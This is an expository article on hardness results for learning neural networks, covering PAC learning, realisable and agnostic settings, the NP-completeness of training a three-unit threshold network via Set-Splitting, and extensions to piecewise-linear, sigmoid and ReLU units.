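# Hardness results for distribution-free learning of neural networks, and why they motivate assuming realisable data

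## What it means to learn a network, and what can be assumed about the data

A neural network is a function built from simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed rule to the result. Training a network means choosing the weights from examples. Computational learning theory studies which functions an algorithm can learn from examples in reasonable time. A series of theorems in this field, beginning in 1988, shows roughly that even for very small networks, no fast algorithm succeeds on every possible data set, provided that certain widely believed conjectures hold. Engineers nevertheless train very large networks every day, so their data or their networks must differ from the worst case in some way that makes training easier. To explain this success, theorists have to make an assumption about what differs. A common first assumption is that some network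 of the chosen kind fits the data perfectly, which simplifies the problem but usually leaves it hard.

### Threshold units and ReLUs

Most of the theorems concern networks with two layers. The inputs x₁, …, xₙ go to a row of hidden units, and one output unit combines the hidden units' results. A threshold unit outputs 1 if its weighted sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. It cuts the input space along a flat boundary, and theorists call the side on which it outputs 1 a halfspace. Take two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the network

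h₁ = 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, otherwise 0
h₂ = 1 if −x₁ − x₂ > −1.5, otherwise 0
y = 1 if h₁ + h₂ > 1.5, otherwise 0.

Here h₁ = 1 when at least one input is 1, h₂ = 1 when at most one is, and the output unit computes the logical AND of the two. So y = 1 when exactly one input is 1, which no single threshold unit can compute. The network is an intersection of two halfspaces. Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2014) point out in *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* that the same construction with k hidden units and an output threshold of k − ½ gives an intersection of k halfspaces.

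A ReLU (rectified linear unit) outputs max(0, z), where z is its weighted sum. Two ReLUs and an output unit that merely adds can compute the same function on the same four inputs:

y = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1).

Between those four points, this y changes gradually, whereas the threshold network's output jumps. Gradient-based training needs the gradual change because the derivative of a threshold is zero almost everywhere. Hardness results for threshold networks still carry over to ReLU networks with twice as many units, provided the size of the weights is not limited. The difference max(0, z) − max(0, z − 1) is 0 for every z ≤ 0 and 1 for every z ≥ 1, so on inputs made of 0s and 1s, a pair of ReLUs with suitably scaled weights can replace each threshold unit.

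### Fitting a training set and predicting new examples

A training set is a list of inputs with their labels. Fitting it means finding weights with which the network reproduces as many of those labels as possible. Learning also requires the network to predict well on new examples from the same source. A lookup table can fit any training set in which no input has two different labels, but it cannot predict the label of an input it does not contain.

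The standard definition of learning goes back to Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*. It starts from a class of functions, for instance everything that a given network can compute as its weights vary. An unknown probability distribution D generates inputs independently, and an unknown function f from the class labels them. The learner receives these labelled examples and two numbers, an accuracy parameter ε and a confidence parameter δ. With probability at least 1 − δ it must return a predictor h such that

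Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε for a new x drawn from D.

Such an h is probably approximately correct, hence the name PAC learning. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, at least 99 runs in 100 should give a predictor that errs on at most one new input in 20. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains why the definition needs both numbers: some inputs are so rare that the sample may never include them, and an unlucky sample may represent D badly. (Valiant's original version used a single parameter for both purposes.)

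A learner is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially in n, 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the function f. For n = 100, a running time of n³ is a million steps, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Servedio also requires the returned predictor to run fast. Otherwise, a learner could return the training data with instructions for an exhaustive search, to be run whenever a prediction is needed.

An efficient learner that works for every distribution and always returns a network of the given class can also solve every fitting problem that has a solution. Given m distinct examples, let D be the distribution that picks each with probability 1/m, and run the learner on D with a target error ε below 1/m. A network that got even one example wrong would have an error of at least 1/m, so the returned network must fit them all. If fitting is hard for a class of networks, this kind of learning is therefore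 hard too.

### Sample size and computing time

In the other direction, fitting gives learning once the sample is large enough. Suppose the learner chooses from a finite set H of predictors and returns one that fits all m examples. A predictor whose true error exceeds ε agrees with m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). H contains at most |H| such bad predictors, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H|·e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ gives the bound that Servedio states:

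m = (1/ε)·(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

The formula depends on |H| only through its logarithm. A network with 100 inputs, two hidden threshold units and one output unit has 205 adjustable numbers: 101 for each hidden unit and 3 for the output. If each occupies 8 bits, there are 2¹⁶⁴⁰ possible settings, and ln|H| is about 1,137. For ε = δ = 0.01 the formula gives about 114,000 examples, which is not many, but an exhaustive search would have to try roughly 10⁴⁹³ settings. With 200 inputs, the sample only about doubles, to 225,000, while the number of settings rises to about 10⁹⁷⁵.

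If the weights can take any real value, H is infinite and the formula no longer applies directly. Blumer et al. (1989) extended Valiant's model to such cases by replacing ln|H| with the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible labelling. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) sets out a counting argument showing that the VC dimension of a threshold network with p weights is at most of order p log p. Livni and colleagues likewise conclude that the number of examples needed grows about linearly with the number of weights, apart from logarithmic factors, and that the obstacle is training time.

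But a search can be easy even when there are far too many settings to try. A single threshold unit with 100 inputs has that many, yet a fast method exists. Each example with label 1 requires the weighted sum to exceed the threshold, and each example with label 0 requires it not to. These are linear inequalities in the unknown weights, and linear programming solves systems of them in polynomial time. Proving that no fast method exists for larger networks therefore requires a different kind of argument from counting settings.

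### Three choices about the learning problem

The definition leaves room for three decisions, which authors combine freely.

Distribution-free learning must succeed for every input distribution D. Servedio defends this requirement by arguing that we may know little in advance about the learner's environment. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, calls the requirement a weak spot of the PAC model, because a single artificial distribution on which learning fails is enough for a negative result. The alternative is to design the algorithm for a known input distribution, often the standard Gaussian, under which each coordinate independently follows a bell curve. Diochnos also describes a compromise, in which one algorithm must succeed for a family of distributions rather than all of them.

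Another assumption concerns the labels. Data are realisable if some function in the class fits every label exactly, so that zero error is attainable and any remaining training error comes from the optimisation. Agnostic learning does not assume this. The labels may be noisy or contradictory, and the learner must reach an error of at most OPT + ε, where OPT is the smallest error that any function in the class achieves. Zhao notes that this bound covers both cases, since OPT = 0 for realisable data.

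Agnostic learning needs more examples. Zhao's bound for finite classes requires (1/2ε²)·(ln 2|H| + ln(1/δ)) examples to bring the training error of every setting within ε of its true error. For the network with 100 inputs, that is about 5.7 million examples, fifty times as many as before, but the number is still polynomial. *Realizable Learning is All You Need* notes that the VC dimension determines learnability in both models. So when a fast algorithm exists for realisable data but not for agnostic data, the obstacle is computing time.

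The agnostic model is the newer of the two. *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (2021) traces it to David Haussler and to Michael Kearns, Robert Schapire and Linda Sellie, who wanted to drop Valiant's restriction on the labels.

The last choice is which predictors the learner may return. A proper learner must return a member of the class, so if the class is two-layer networks with three units, it must return one of those. An improper learner may return any predictor that runs fast, including a larger network or something that is not a network.

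Each choice has a harder and an easier version. An agnostic learner also handles realisable data, a distribution-free learner also handles Gaussian inputs, and a proper learner also meets the looser requirement for improper learning. An algorithm for the harder version of a problem therefore also solves the easier one, so a lower bound for the easier version also applies to the harder one. A lower bound is most informative when it holds for the easier version of every choice.

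### Reductions and NP-completeness

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast algorithm can check a proposed solution. Deciding whether a threshold network can fit a training set is in NP, because we can check proposed weights by running the network on each example. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a fast way to turn every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer, so a fast algorithm for B would also solve A. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for all of NP, which is what P = NP means.

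Hardness results for learning must assume at least that P ≠ NP, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved. Servedio observes that if P = NP, a fast algorithm could find a predictor in any reasonable class that fits the data, and by the sample bound this algorithm would be an efficient proper learner.

Servedio's worked example of a reduction starts from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether the nodes of a graph can be coloured with three colours so that no edge joins two nodes of the same colour. The target is the class of three-term formulas, each an OR of three ANDs of input bits or negated input bits. The reduction turns each node i into a positive example with a 0 in position i and 1s elsewhere, and each edge between i and j into a negative example with 0s in positions i and j and 1s elsewhere. A triangle gives the positive examples 011, 101 and 110 and the negative examples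 001, 010 and 100.

A valid colouring yields a formula that fits. The formula is an OR of one term per colour, and each term is the AND of the bits of all nodes that do not have that colour. For the triangle this gives (x₂ AND x₃) OR (x₁ AND x₃) OR (x₁ AND x₂), which labels all six strings correctly. Conversely, a formula that fits yields a valid colouring if each node's colour is the number of a term that is true on its positive example. If both ends of an edge had the same colour, the corresponding term could contain neither of their bits and no negated bit. It would therefore also be true on the edge's negative example, which contradicts the fit.

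We can now run an efficient proper learner on these examples and check whether its formula fits them. If a colouring exists, the data are realisable, so the learner will very probably find a formula that fits. If no colouring exists, no formula fits. The learner would therefore solve the colouring problem, which is impossible unless NP = RP, meaning that fast randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP. The argument uses the learner's guarantee only for realisable data. According to *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity* (2013), hardness proofs for proper learning usually work this way, by showing that it is NP-hard to tell a realisable sample from an unrealisable one.

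An improper learner can avoid this obstacle by returning a longer kind of formula. By the distributive law, every three-term formula equals an AND of ORs with three entries each. At most (2n)³ such ORs exist. The learner starts with all of them, deletes each one that is false on some positive example, and returns the AND of the rest. It never deletes an OR that belongs to the target, so the result also rejects every negative example. Since allowing a different form of output can make a hard class easy to learn, lower bounds against improper learners need other methods, and so far they have relied on stronger assumptions, many of them cryptographic.

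A worst-case theorem rules out any algorithm that is both fast and correct on every instance. An algorithm could still be fast on nearly all instances, or on all the data sets that people actually collect. The theorem also concerns how running time grows with n, rather than any one data set of fixed size. The hard training sets in the example encode colouring puzzles, and there is no particular reason to think that photographs do. Zhao similarly warns against taking hardness theorems for small networks as proof that such networks are impossible to train in practice. Still, anyone who guarantees efficient training has to state an assumption that excludes the encoded puzzles.

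### One problem under different assumptions

The table shows results for learning a single threshold unit under each of the three choices. For comparison, it also includes the smallest interesting network, an AND of two threshold units. "Polynomial" refers to running time.

| Inputs | Labels | Predictor | One threshold unit | AND of two threshold units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any distribution | Realisable | Proper | Polynomial | NP-hard |
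| Any distribution | Realisable | Improper | Polynomial | Open |
| Any distribution | Agnostic | Proper | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Any distribution | Agnostic | Improper | Hard under average-case assumptions | Hard under average-case assumptions |
| Gaussian | Realisable | Improper | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Gaussian | Agnostic | Proper | Polynomial for each fixed ε | Polynomial for each fixed ε |

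The difficulty of learning a single unit depends almost entirely on the labels. One wrong label can make the system of inequalities contradictory, and the learner must then choose which inequalities to give up. Servedio reports that even if some threshold unit classifies 99% of the examples correctly, finding one that classifies 51% correctly is NP-hard. For improper learners, *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression* (2023) lists even slightly-better-than-chance prediction as hard in the distribution-free agnostic model. This hardness extends to the AND of two units, because the AND of two identical units computes the same function as one.

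Assuming Gaussian inputs makes faster agnostic learning possible. *Agnostic Proper Learning of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2021) gives a proper agnostic learner for one unit whose running time is n to a power that depends on 1/ε, and *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) does the same for intersections of several halfspaces. These running times are polynomial in n only for fixed ε, and they grow quickly as the required accuracy rises.

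With two units, learning becomes difficult even on realisable data. A positive example gives one inequality for each unit, but a negative example shows only that at least one unit must output 0, not which one. Alman, Patel and Servedio (2026), in *Learning Functions of Halfspaces*, call this the credit assignment problem. With m negative examples, there are up to 2ᵐ ways to choose which unit outputs 0 on each. Their improper algorithm runs in time 2 to the power √n, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, and is the first to take less than exponential time for arbitrary inputs. Whether polynomial time is possible remains open, as *Beyond Multi-Index Models* (2026) confirms.

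The problem is known to be hard for proper learners, and Servedio cites a proof that it stays hard even if the learner may return any function of k threshold units, for any constant k. It also stays hard when the examples are kept away from the boundaries. Such a margin lets the Perceptron algorithm learn one threshold unit quickly, but for two, *Learning Intersections of Two Margin Halfspaces under Factorizable Distributions* (2025) notes that it remains hard to find an intersection of any constant number of halfspaces that predicts better than chance.

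## Fitting a network of three threshold units is NP-complete

The first proof that fitting an AND of two threshold units is hard dates from the 1980s, when backpropagation was new. Backpropagation calculates how the training error changes with each weight, so that an algorithm can adjust all the weights of a multi-layer network a little at each step. Training this way was very slow, and researchers wanted to know whether a better algorithm would help or whether the task itself was hard.

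### What Judd and Megiddo had shown

In 1987 Stephen Judd framed training as the problem of deciding whether any weights let a given network get every example in a given training set right, and he proved this problem NP-complete. Blum and Rivest note in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* that Judd's proof also shows the problem remains NP-complete when the network only has to get two thirds of the examples right.

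Judd (1988), in *Neural Network Design and the Complexity of Learning*, compares the problem with Valiant's model. Valiant's learner must build a formula without knowing its parts or their arrangement in advance, whereas Judd's learner receives the complete wiring of the network and only has to fill in what each unit computes. Even so, no efficient algorithm solves the problem in general unless P = NP. Judd then looked for easier cases among shallow networks, which have bounded depth and unlimited width. Their difficulty depends on how the parts of the network that feed different outputs overlap. Training takes polynomial time if the graph of these overlaps is close enough to a tree, but it is NP-complete if the graph is a flat grid.

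Judd's proof left open the possibility, important in practice, that any one small, regular network is easy to train. The proof treats the network as part of the input, so the reduction builds a different network for each puzzle it encodes. These networks have irregular connections and need more hidden units as the number of inputs grows.

Nimrod Megiddo approached a similar problem from geometry in *On the Complexity of Polyhedral Separability* (1988). Given two sets of points, P and Q, he asked whether there are two planes (hyperplanes in more than three dimensions) such that every point of P lies on the same side of both, while every point of Q lies beyond at least one of them. An AND of two threshold units computes exactly this separation. Megiddo had proved the problem NP-complete in a 1986 report that preceded the journal article.

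In Megiddo's proof, the two planes encode an assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula. For each variable j, the construction puts points of P at distance 1/7 from the origin in both directions along axis j, and points of Q at distance 1/6. The origin also belongs to P, so we can scale the equations of the planes to x·z = 1 and y·z = 1. The points of P then force the weights xⱼ and yⱼ to lie between −7 and 7, and the points of Q force one of them above 6 and the other below −6. The sign of xⱼ gives the truth value of variable j. For each clause of the formula, one more point of P excludes the assignments that violate that clause.

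This construction needs points at two different distances along the same axis. If every input is 0 or 1, each axis has only one point besides the origin, so the proof fails, as Blum and Rivest observe.

### The theorem and its geometry

Blum and Rivest fixed the network's architecture except for the number of inputs, n. Each input is 0 or 1, two hidden threshold units both receive every input, and a threshold output unit receives the two hidden outputs. They proved that deciding whether some choice of weights and thresholds fits a given training set is NP-complete. They presented the result in 1988, and the journal version followed in 1992.

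The problem is in NP only if a proposed solution is short enough to write down and check. Megiddo notes that if two separating planes exist for points with integer coordinates, then two such planes exist whose coefficients are fractions of polynomial length.

In the hardness proof, each training example is a corner of an n-dimensional cube, called a plus point if its label is 1 and a minus point if its label is 0. Each hidden unit cuts the cube with a plane. Two planes make at most four regions, which Blum and Rivest call quadrants, and the output unit can give two points different labels only if they lie in different quadrants.

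Of the 16 functions of two bits, a threshold unit can compute 14, all except XOR (true when exactly one of the two bits is 1) and its negation. Two of the 14 are constant and four depend on one hidden unit alone, so that a single plane does all the work. Another four output 1 in exactly one quadrant, as AND does, and the last four output 0 in exactly one quadrant, as OR does. A training set with both labels therefore has a perfect fit exactly if one of these holds:

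- a single plane separates the plus points from the minus points;
- two planes confine the plus points to one quadrant that contains no minus point;
- two planes confine the minus points to one quadrant that contains no plus point.

The proof first treats confinement of the plus points by itself and afterwards adds examples that exclude the other two possibilities.

### From splitting a set to separating points

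The reduction starts from Set-Splitting, which László Lovász proved NP-complete. Given a finite set S and a list of subsets C₁, …, Cₘ, the problem is to decide whether we can divide S into two parts, S₁ and S₂, so that no Cⱼ lies entirely in one part. We take S = {1, …, n} and assume that each Cⱼ has at least two elements, since a one-element subset makes a split impossible.

The training set contains these points:

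- The origin, with all coordinates 0, is a plus point.
- For each element i, the point pᵢ with a 1 in position i and 0s elsewhere is a minus point.
- For each subset Cⱼ, the point with 1s at the positions of its elements is a plus point. It equals the sum of the corresponding pᵢ.

If a split exists, two planes confine the plus points. Let the first hidden unit output 1 when

a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ > −½, where aᵢ = −1 if i is in S₁ and aᵢ = n otherwise.

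At the origin the sum is 0, so the unit outputs 1. At pᵢ the sum is −1 if i is in S₁, so the unit outputs 0. At the plus point of a subset Cⱼ, at least one element lies outside S₁ and contributes n. At most n − 1 elements contribute −1 each, so the sum is at least 1 and the unit outputs 1. The second unit uses S₂ in the same way. Every plus point then gets a 1 from both units and every minus point gets a 0 from one of them, so an AND at the output fits all the labels.

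Conversely, suppose that two planes confine the plus points to one quadrant. We can assume that both units output 1 there, reversing the signs of a unit's weights if necessary. We put i into S₁ if the first plane cuts off pᵢ, and into S₂ otherwise. If i is in S₂, the second plane must cut off pᵢ, because no minus point lies in the quadrant.

Now suppose some Cⱼ lay entirely in S₁, and let t be the first unit's threshold. The unit outputs 1 at the origin, where the weighted sum is 0, so t is negative. For each i in Cⱼ, the unit outputs 0 at pᵢ, so aᵢ ≤ t. The weighted sum at the plus point of Cⱼ is the sum of these weights, so it is at most |Cⱼ|·t, which is less than t because t is negative. The first plane would therefore cut off a plus point, which contradicts the confinement. The same argument applies to S₂, so the two parts split every subset.

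The argument depends on the label of the origin, because without it t could be positive, and several weights could each be below t while their sum was above t.

### A worked instance

Take the elements 1, 2, 3 and the subsets {1,2} and {2,3}. The parts {2} and {1,3} split both. With n = 3, the formula gives the planes

3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ = −½ and −x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ = −½.

The first plane should cut off the minus point of element 2, and the second should cut off the minus points of elements 1 and 3. The unit outputs 0 when the sum is below −½.

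| Point | Label | 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ | −x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ | Cut off by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | plus | 0 | 0 | neither |
| 100 | minus | 3 | −1 | second plane |
| 010 | minus | −1 | 3 | first plane |
| 001 | minus | 3 | −1 | second plane |
| 110 | plus | 2 | 2 | neither |
| 011 | plus | 2 | 2 | neither |

If we add the subset {1,3}, the training set gains the plus point 101. The two sums at that point are 6 and −2, so the second plane cuts it off and the network misclassifies it. No other split works, because dividing the elements into {1} and {2,3}, {2} and {1,3}, or {3} and {1,2} leaves one of the three subsets whole, and keeping all three elements together leaves every subset whole. Geometrically, two planes have to cut off three minus points, so one plane must cut off at least two of them. That plane then also cuts off their sum, which is a plus point.

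### Six points that force an AND

So far the reduction works only if the output unit computes an AND. If it can compute an OR instead, some network fits the training set of every Set-Splitting instance, including the unsolvable one above. Every minus point has exactly one coordinate equal to 1, while every plus point has none or at least two. In this network, one hidden unit outputs 1 when the coordinates add up to less than ½, the other outputs 1 when they add up to more than 1½, and the output unit computes the OR of the two. The minus points lie between two parallel planes, which is the third of the possibilities listed earlier.

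Blum and Rivest remove this escape with a gadget, a fixed group of extra examples. It uses three new coordinates, which are 0 at all the old points. The six new points are 0 in the old coordinates, and in the new ones they are

plus: 101, 011
minus: 100, 010, 001, 111.

The origin is a plus point as well, so seven corners of this small cube have labels.

Blum and Rivest state without proof that no single plane separates these seven points and that no two planes confine the minus points to one quadrant. A short calculation shows why. Any two of the three plus points have the same sum as two minus points:

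000 + 101 = 100 + 001
000 + 011 = 010 + 001
101 + 011 = 001 + 111.

Suppose that two planes confined the minus points to one quadrant. Each of the three plus points would lie beyond at least one plane, so one plane would have at least two plus points beyond it and all the minus points on its near side. The weighted sums at these two plus points would add up to less than the weighted sums at any two minus points. But some pair of minus points has the same vector sum as the two plus points, so the two totals must be equal, which is a contradiction. A single separating plane is impossible for the same reason, because it would have all three plus points beyond it.

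An existing confinement of the plus points, on the other hand, survives the addition of the gadget. Add x₄ + x₅ − x₆ to the first unit's weighted sum and subtract it from the second's. In the worked instance the network becomes

h₁ = 1 if 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ + x₄ + x₅ − x₆ > −½, otherwise 0
h₂ = 1 if −x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ − x₄ − x₅ + x₆ > −½, otherwise 0
y = 1 if h₁ + h₂ > 1½, otherwise 0.

At the two new plus points, both added terms are 0, so y = 1. At the new minus points, the first sum is −1 at 001 and the second sum is −1 at 100, 010 and 111, so y = 0 at all four. This network fits all twelve examples. Adding {1,3} to the subsets gives thirteen examples, which no weights fit. In general, some weights fit all n + m + 7 examples if and only if the subsets have a split. Since a computer can generate the examples quickly, a fast test for a perfect fit would give a fast algorithm for Set-Splitting, and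 therefore for every problem in NP.

### Realisable data and proper learning

The theorem concerns deciding whether any weights fit the data perfectly, but it also limits training algorithms, which search for those weights. It implies that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a perfect fit whenever one exists.

Suppose that an algorithm finds a perfect fit within n³ steps whenever one exists. On other data, it might return useless weights or run forever. We run it on the examples from the reduction, stop it after n³ steps, and test any weights it has produced on every example. If the weights fit, a fit exists. Otherwise, no fit exists, because the algorithm would have found it in time. This procedure would solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. The same argument works for any polynomial time limit, so unless P = NP, no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can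 fit this network to all realisable data.

The hidden network that produces the labels can also be simple. In the worked instance, its weights are 3, 1 and −1. But the algorithm is given only the labels, and it has to find the split to recover suitable weights.

Blum and Rivest state their results for algorithms that receive all the examples at once. They point out that training is at least as hard for an incremental algorithm such as backpropagation, which receives one example at a time.

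The reduction to proper PAC learning is the same as for graph colouring. We put equal probability on each of the M = n + m + 7 examples and run a proper learner with δ = ½ and ε = 1/(2M), which is 1/24 for the twelve examples above. If a perfect fit exists, the learner finds one with probability at least ½. If none exists, any network it returns misclassifies at least one example, which we detect by checking the network on all M examples.

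The procedure therefore never answers "yes" wrongly, and it misses a true "yes" at most half the time. Twenty independent runs reduce the chance of a miss to less than one in a million. A problem with a fast procedure of this kind belongs to the class RP. In *On the Complexity of Training Neural Networks with Continuous Activation Functions*, DasGupta, Siegelmann and Sontag (1995) give this argument in detail for a network with the same layout but different hidden units, including the time limit for a learner that fails to halt. They also note that P is contained in RP and RP in NP, and that nobody knows whether either inclusion is strict. Because Set-Splitting is NP-complete, a polynomial-time proper learner for the three-unit network would give RP = NP. This hardness result therefore assumes RP ≠ NP, which implies P ≠ NP and might be stronger. It needs RP ≠ NP because the procedure uses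 random draws, as Servedio explains for the colouring example.

### Variants of the network

Blum and Rivest list several extensions without proof. The problem stays NP-complete if the two hidden units must have the same weights and differ only in their thresholds, or if every weight must be +1 or −1. So the difficulty does not come from weights that are very large or need many decimal places. With 100 inputs and weights of ±1, a hidden unit still has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sign patterns.

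Training remains hard with more hidden units if the output unit must compute the AND of them all. Blum and Rivest state this for any number of hidden units up to a polynomial in n, such as n². For a fixed number k, the reduction suggests why. Each hidden unit can cut off the minus points of one part, so k units can fit the examples if and only if the elements can be divided into k parts with no subset inside a single part. DasGupta and colleagues note that this version of Set-Splitting is NP-complete for k of two or more, even if every subset has three elements. The smallest number of hidden units that fits the data is then the smallest number of parts. Blum and Rivest conclude that even a good estimate of how many hidden units a training set needs is probably hard to compute.

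The number of inputs matters more, since fitting a fixed number of hidden threshold units takes polynomial time if the number of inputs is also fixed. DasGupta and colleagues show this by adapting a result of Megiddo's. A plane can divide M points in d dimensions in at most about Mᵈ ways, so for fixed d an algorithm can try every combination of planes. If the number of hidden units may grow, the problem is hard again even with two inputs. Megiddo proved that separating two sets of points in the plane with k lines is NP-complete when k is part of the input. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (2023) proves a corresponding result for two-layer threshold networks that must reach zero error. Its method also works for ReLU networks, whereas Blum and Rivest left open whether their theorem extends to smooth units such as sigmoids.

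Later work showed that even simpler functions are hard to learn when the learner may return any function of k threshold units. Servedio surveys a 2021 proof of this, which also assumes RP ≠ NP. The unknown function in that proof is an OR of just two ANDs of input bits and their negations, which a three-unit network can compute.

### Changing the representation

All of these results restrict the form of the answer, and Blum and Rivest showed how much this restriction can matter. In their example, fitting a network whose output unit computes XOR is NP-complete if inputs may take three values instead of two. But whenever such a network can fit a training set, so can a single threshold unit that receives the original inputs and all products of pairs of inputs.

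To see why, suppose that the hidden units output 1 when L₁(x) = a·x − a₀ and L₂(x) = b·x − b₀ are positive. After a slight shift of the thresholds, no example lies exactly on a plane. The XOR of the two outputs is then 1 exactly when L₁ and L₂ have opposite signs, that is, when L₁(x)·L₂(x) < 0. Multiplying out gives

L₁(x)·L₂(x) = Σᵢⱼ aᵢbⱼxᵢxⱼ − b₀ Σᵢ aᵢxᵢ − a₀ Σⱼ bⱼxⱼ + a₀b₀.

This expression is quadratic in the inputs but linear in the list of inputs and their products. With 100 original inputs, the list has 5,150 entries, including squares. A single unit that receives the list can compute the expression's sign, and linear programming finds suitable weights in polynomial time. These weights fit the data, but they need not factor into an L₁ and an L₂, so they do not solve the original fitting problem.

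Product inputs are even more effective on the examples from the main reduction. Let s be the sum of the first n coordinates and let u = xₙ₊₁ + xₙ₊₂ − xₙ₊₃. Consider the rule

y = 1 if s² − 2s − u² > −½, otherwise 0.

A single threshold unit can compute this rule from the inputs and their products. The expression is 0 at the origin, 1 − 2 = −1 at each pᵢ, and r(r − 2) at the plus point of a subset with r elements, which is never negative for r ≥ 2. The gadget's plus points have u = 0, and its minus points have u² = 1. The rule therefore labels every example correctly in every instance, whether or not a split exists. A learner allowed to return it would make no errors on these training sets and would not need to look at them, but finding a three-unit network that labels every example correctly is as hard as Set-Splitting.

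Zhao therefore describes the theorem as a hardness result for fitting with a required representation. Such a requirement can make even a single threshold unit hard to learn. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) cites a proof by Leonard Pitt and Valiant that units whose weights must all be 0 or 1 have no efficient proper learner unless RP = NP. Linear programming solves the problem if the learner may return a unit with arbitrary weights.

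Blum and Rivest concluded from this that finding a suitable network and input encoding for the problem matters in practice. DasGupta and colleagues similarly recommend methods that change the network during training, for instance by adding units, because the theorems apply to a fixed network. Neither recommendation is guaranteed to work for every data set that a three-unit network can label. The product argument depends on XOR, which only requires knowing whether L₁ and L₂ have opposite signs. An AND must also distinguish the case where both are positive from the case where both are negative, and the product is positive in both.

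## Fitting networks of sigmoid and ReLU units

Blum and Rivest conjectured, but did not prove, that fitting is also NP-complete for networks of sigmoid units, whose output rises from 0 to 1 along a smooth S-shaped curve.

Whether it is hard to fit a network of sigmoid units depends on the exact shape of the sigmoid. DasGupta and colleagues cite a construction by Eduardo Sontag of S-shaped functions that are bounded and infinitely differentiable, yet let a small network fit any training set. With such units, a program asked whether the network can fit a given training set could always answer "yes" without reading the data. Nobody would choose these functions in practice, but because they exist, each kind of unit needs its own hardness proof.

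### Piecewise-linear units

DasGupta, Siegelmann and Sontag (1994) gave the first hardness proof for a continuous unit in *On a Learnability Question Associated to Neural Networks with Continuous Activations*. Each hidden unit outputs 0 if its weighted sum is negative, 1 if the sum exceeds 1, and the sum itself in between. The network otherwise has the same layout as Blum and Rivest's. Fitting it is also NP-complete, and the reduction again starts from Set-Splitting, with a minus point for each element and a plus point for each subset.

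The new difficulty is that clipped units can bevel a corner. Let p and q be the two weighted sums, and suppose the output unit outputs 1 when clip(p) + clip(q) < ½. This happens exactly when p < ½, q < ½ and p + q < ½. Two threshold units would confine the plus points with two planes, whereas here a third plane cuts across the edge where those two meet. In general, the plus points satisfy

a·x > t₁, b·x > t₂ and (a + b)·x > c,

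where all three thresholds are negative because the origin is a plus point. Some minus points may now lie beyond the third plane only, and then the fit does not directly say which part of the split their elements belong to.

DasGupta and colleagues prove that these leftover elements can always join one of the two parts. One way is to put leftover element i into S₁ if aᵢ ≤ 0 and into S₂ otherwise. Suppose some subset then lay entirely in S₁. If it contained only leftovers, the third plane would cut off its plus point, because each leftover has aᵢ + bᵢ ≤ c. So the subset must contain an element with aᵢ ≤ t₁, and none of its other elements has a positive weight in a. The first plane would therefore cut off the plus point, which contradicts the fit. The same argument works for S₂, because a leftover with aᵢ > 0 must have bᵢ < 0.

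As in the threshold proof, extra examples exclude the other rules that the output unit could compute, but here they need five new coordinates instead of three. The problem stays hard when all weights are small whole numbers, as it does for threshold units.

### Sigmoids

For the standard sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), DasGupta and colleagues conjectured that fitting is hard but did not prove it. Hammer (1998), in *Training a Sigmoidal Network is Difficult*, proved that fitting a network with two such hidden units is NP-hard when the output weights must not exceed a fixed bound B and the final weighted sum must differ from the decision threshold by at least a fixed margin ε on every example.

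A network of two sigmoids separates plus from minus points along a curved surface. The proof assumes a margin and a weight bound because, without them, a surface that encodes a valid split might differ only slightly, and only in a bounded region, from one that the proof has to exclude. These conditions also let Hammer extend the theorem to any function that a scaled and shifted sigmoid approximates well, such as tanh. They are mild, since people who train networks in practice also keep weights bounded and prefer clear decisions.

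Hammer lists other proofs for sigmoids, which have different restrictions. Höffgen's covers weights that take only two values, Šíma's holds, for example, when the output unit's threshold is 0, and Vu's is about reaching a small squared error.

Hammer's theorem shows that the problem is NP-hard but does not establish that it is NP-complete, because it is unclear whether the problem is in NP. There is no limit on the size of the first-layer weights or the number of digits they need, so a proposed solution might be too long to check in polynomial time.

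### When the solution needs real numbers

The same doubt arises for ReLU networks, and there researchers have settled it. The relevant class is ∃ℝ, short for the existential theory of the reals. It contains every problem that reduces to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a solution in real numbers. An example is the system

X + X = Y, X·Y = 1.

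It implies 2X² = 1, so X must be 1/√2 or −1/√2. A solution exists, but X is not a fraction of integers or a finite decimal. Solutions to problems in NP must be short finite strings, whereas solutions to problems in ∃ℝ may consist of arbitrary real numbers. NP is contained in ∃ℝ, and ∃ℝ is contained in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory. Most researchers believe that both inclusions are strict.

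ReLU fitting belongs to ∃ℝ because a ReLU is easy to describe with polynomials. The equation r = max(0, z) holds exactly when

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z and r·(r − z) = 0.

We treat all weights as unknowns, add one unknown r for each hidden unit on each example, and require the outputs to equal the labels. The resulting system has a real solution exactly when some weights fit the data. This translation fails for the standard sigmoid because eᶻ is not a polynomial. For sigmoids, it is not clear whether any algorithm, however slow, can decide if an exact fit exists.

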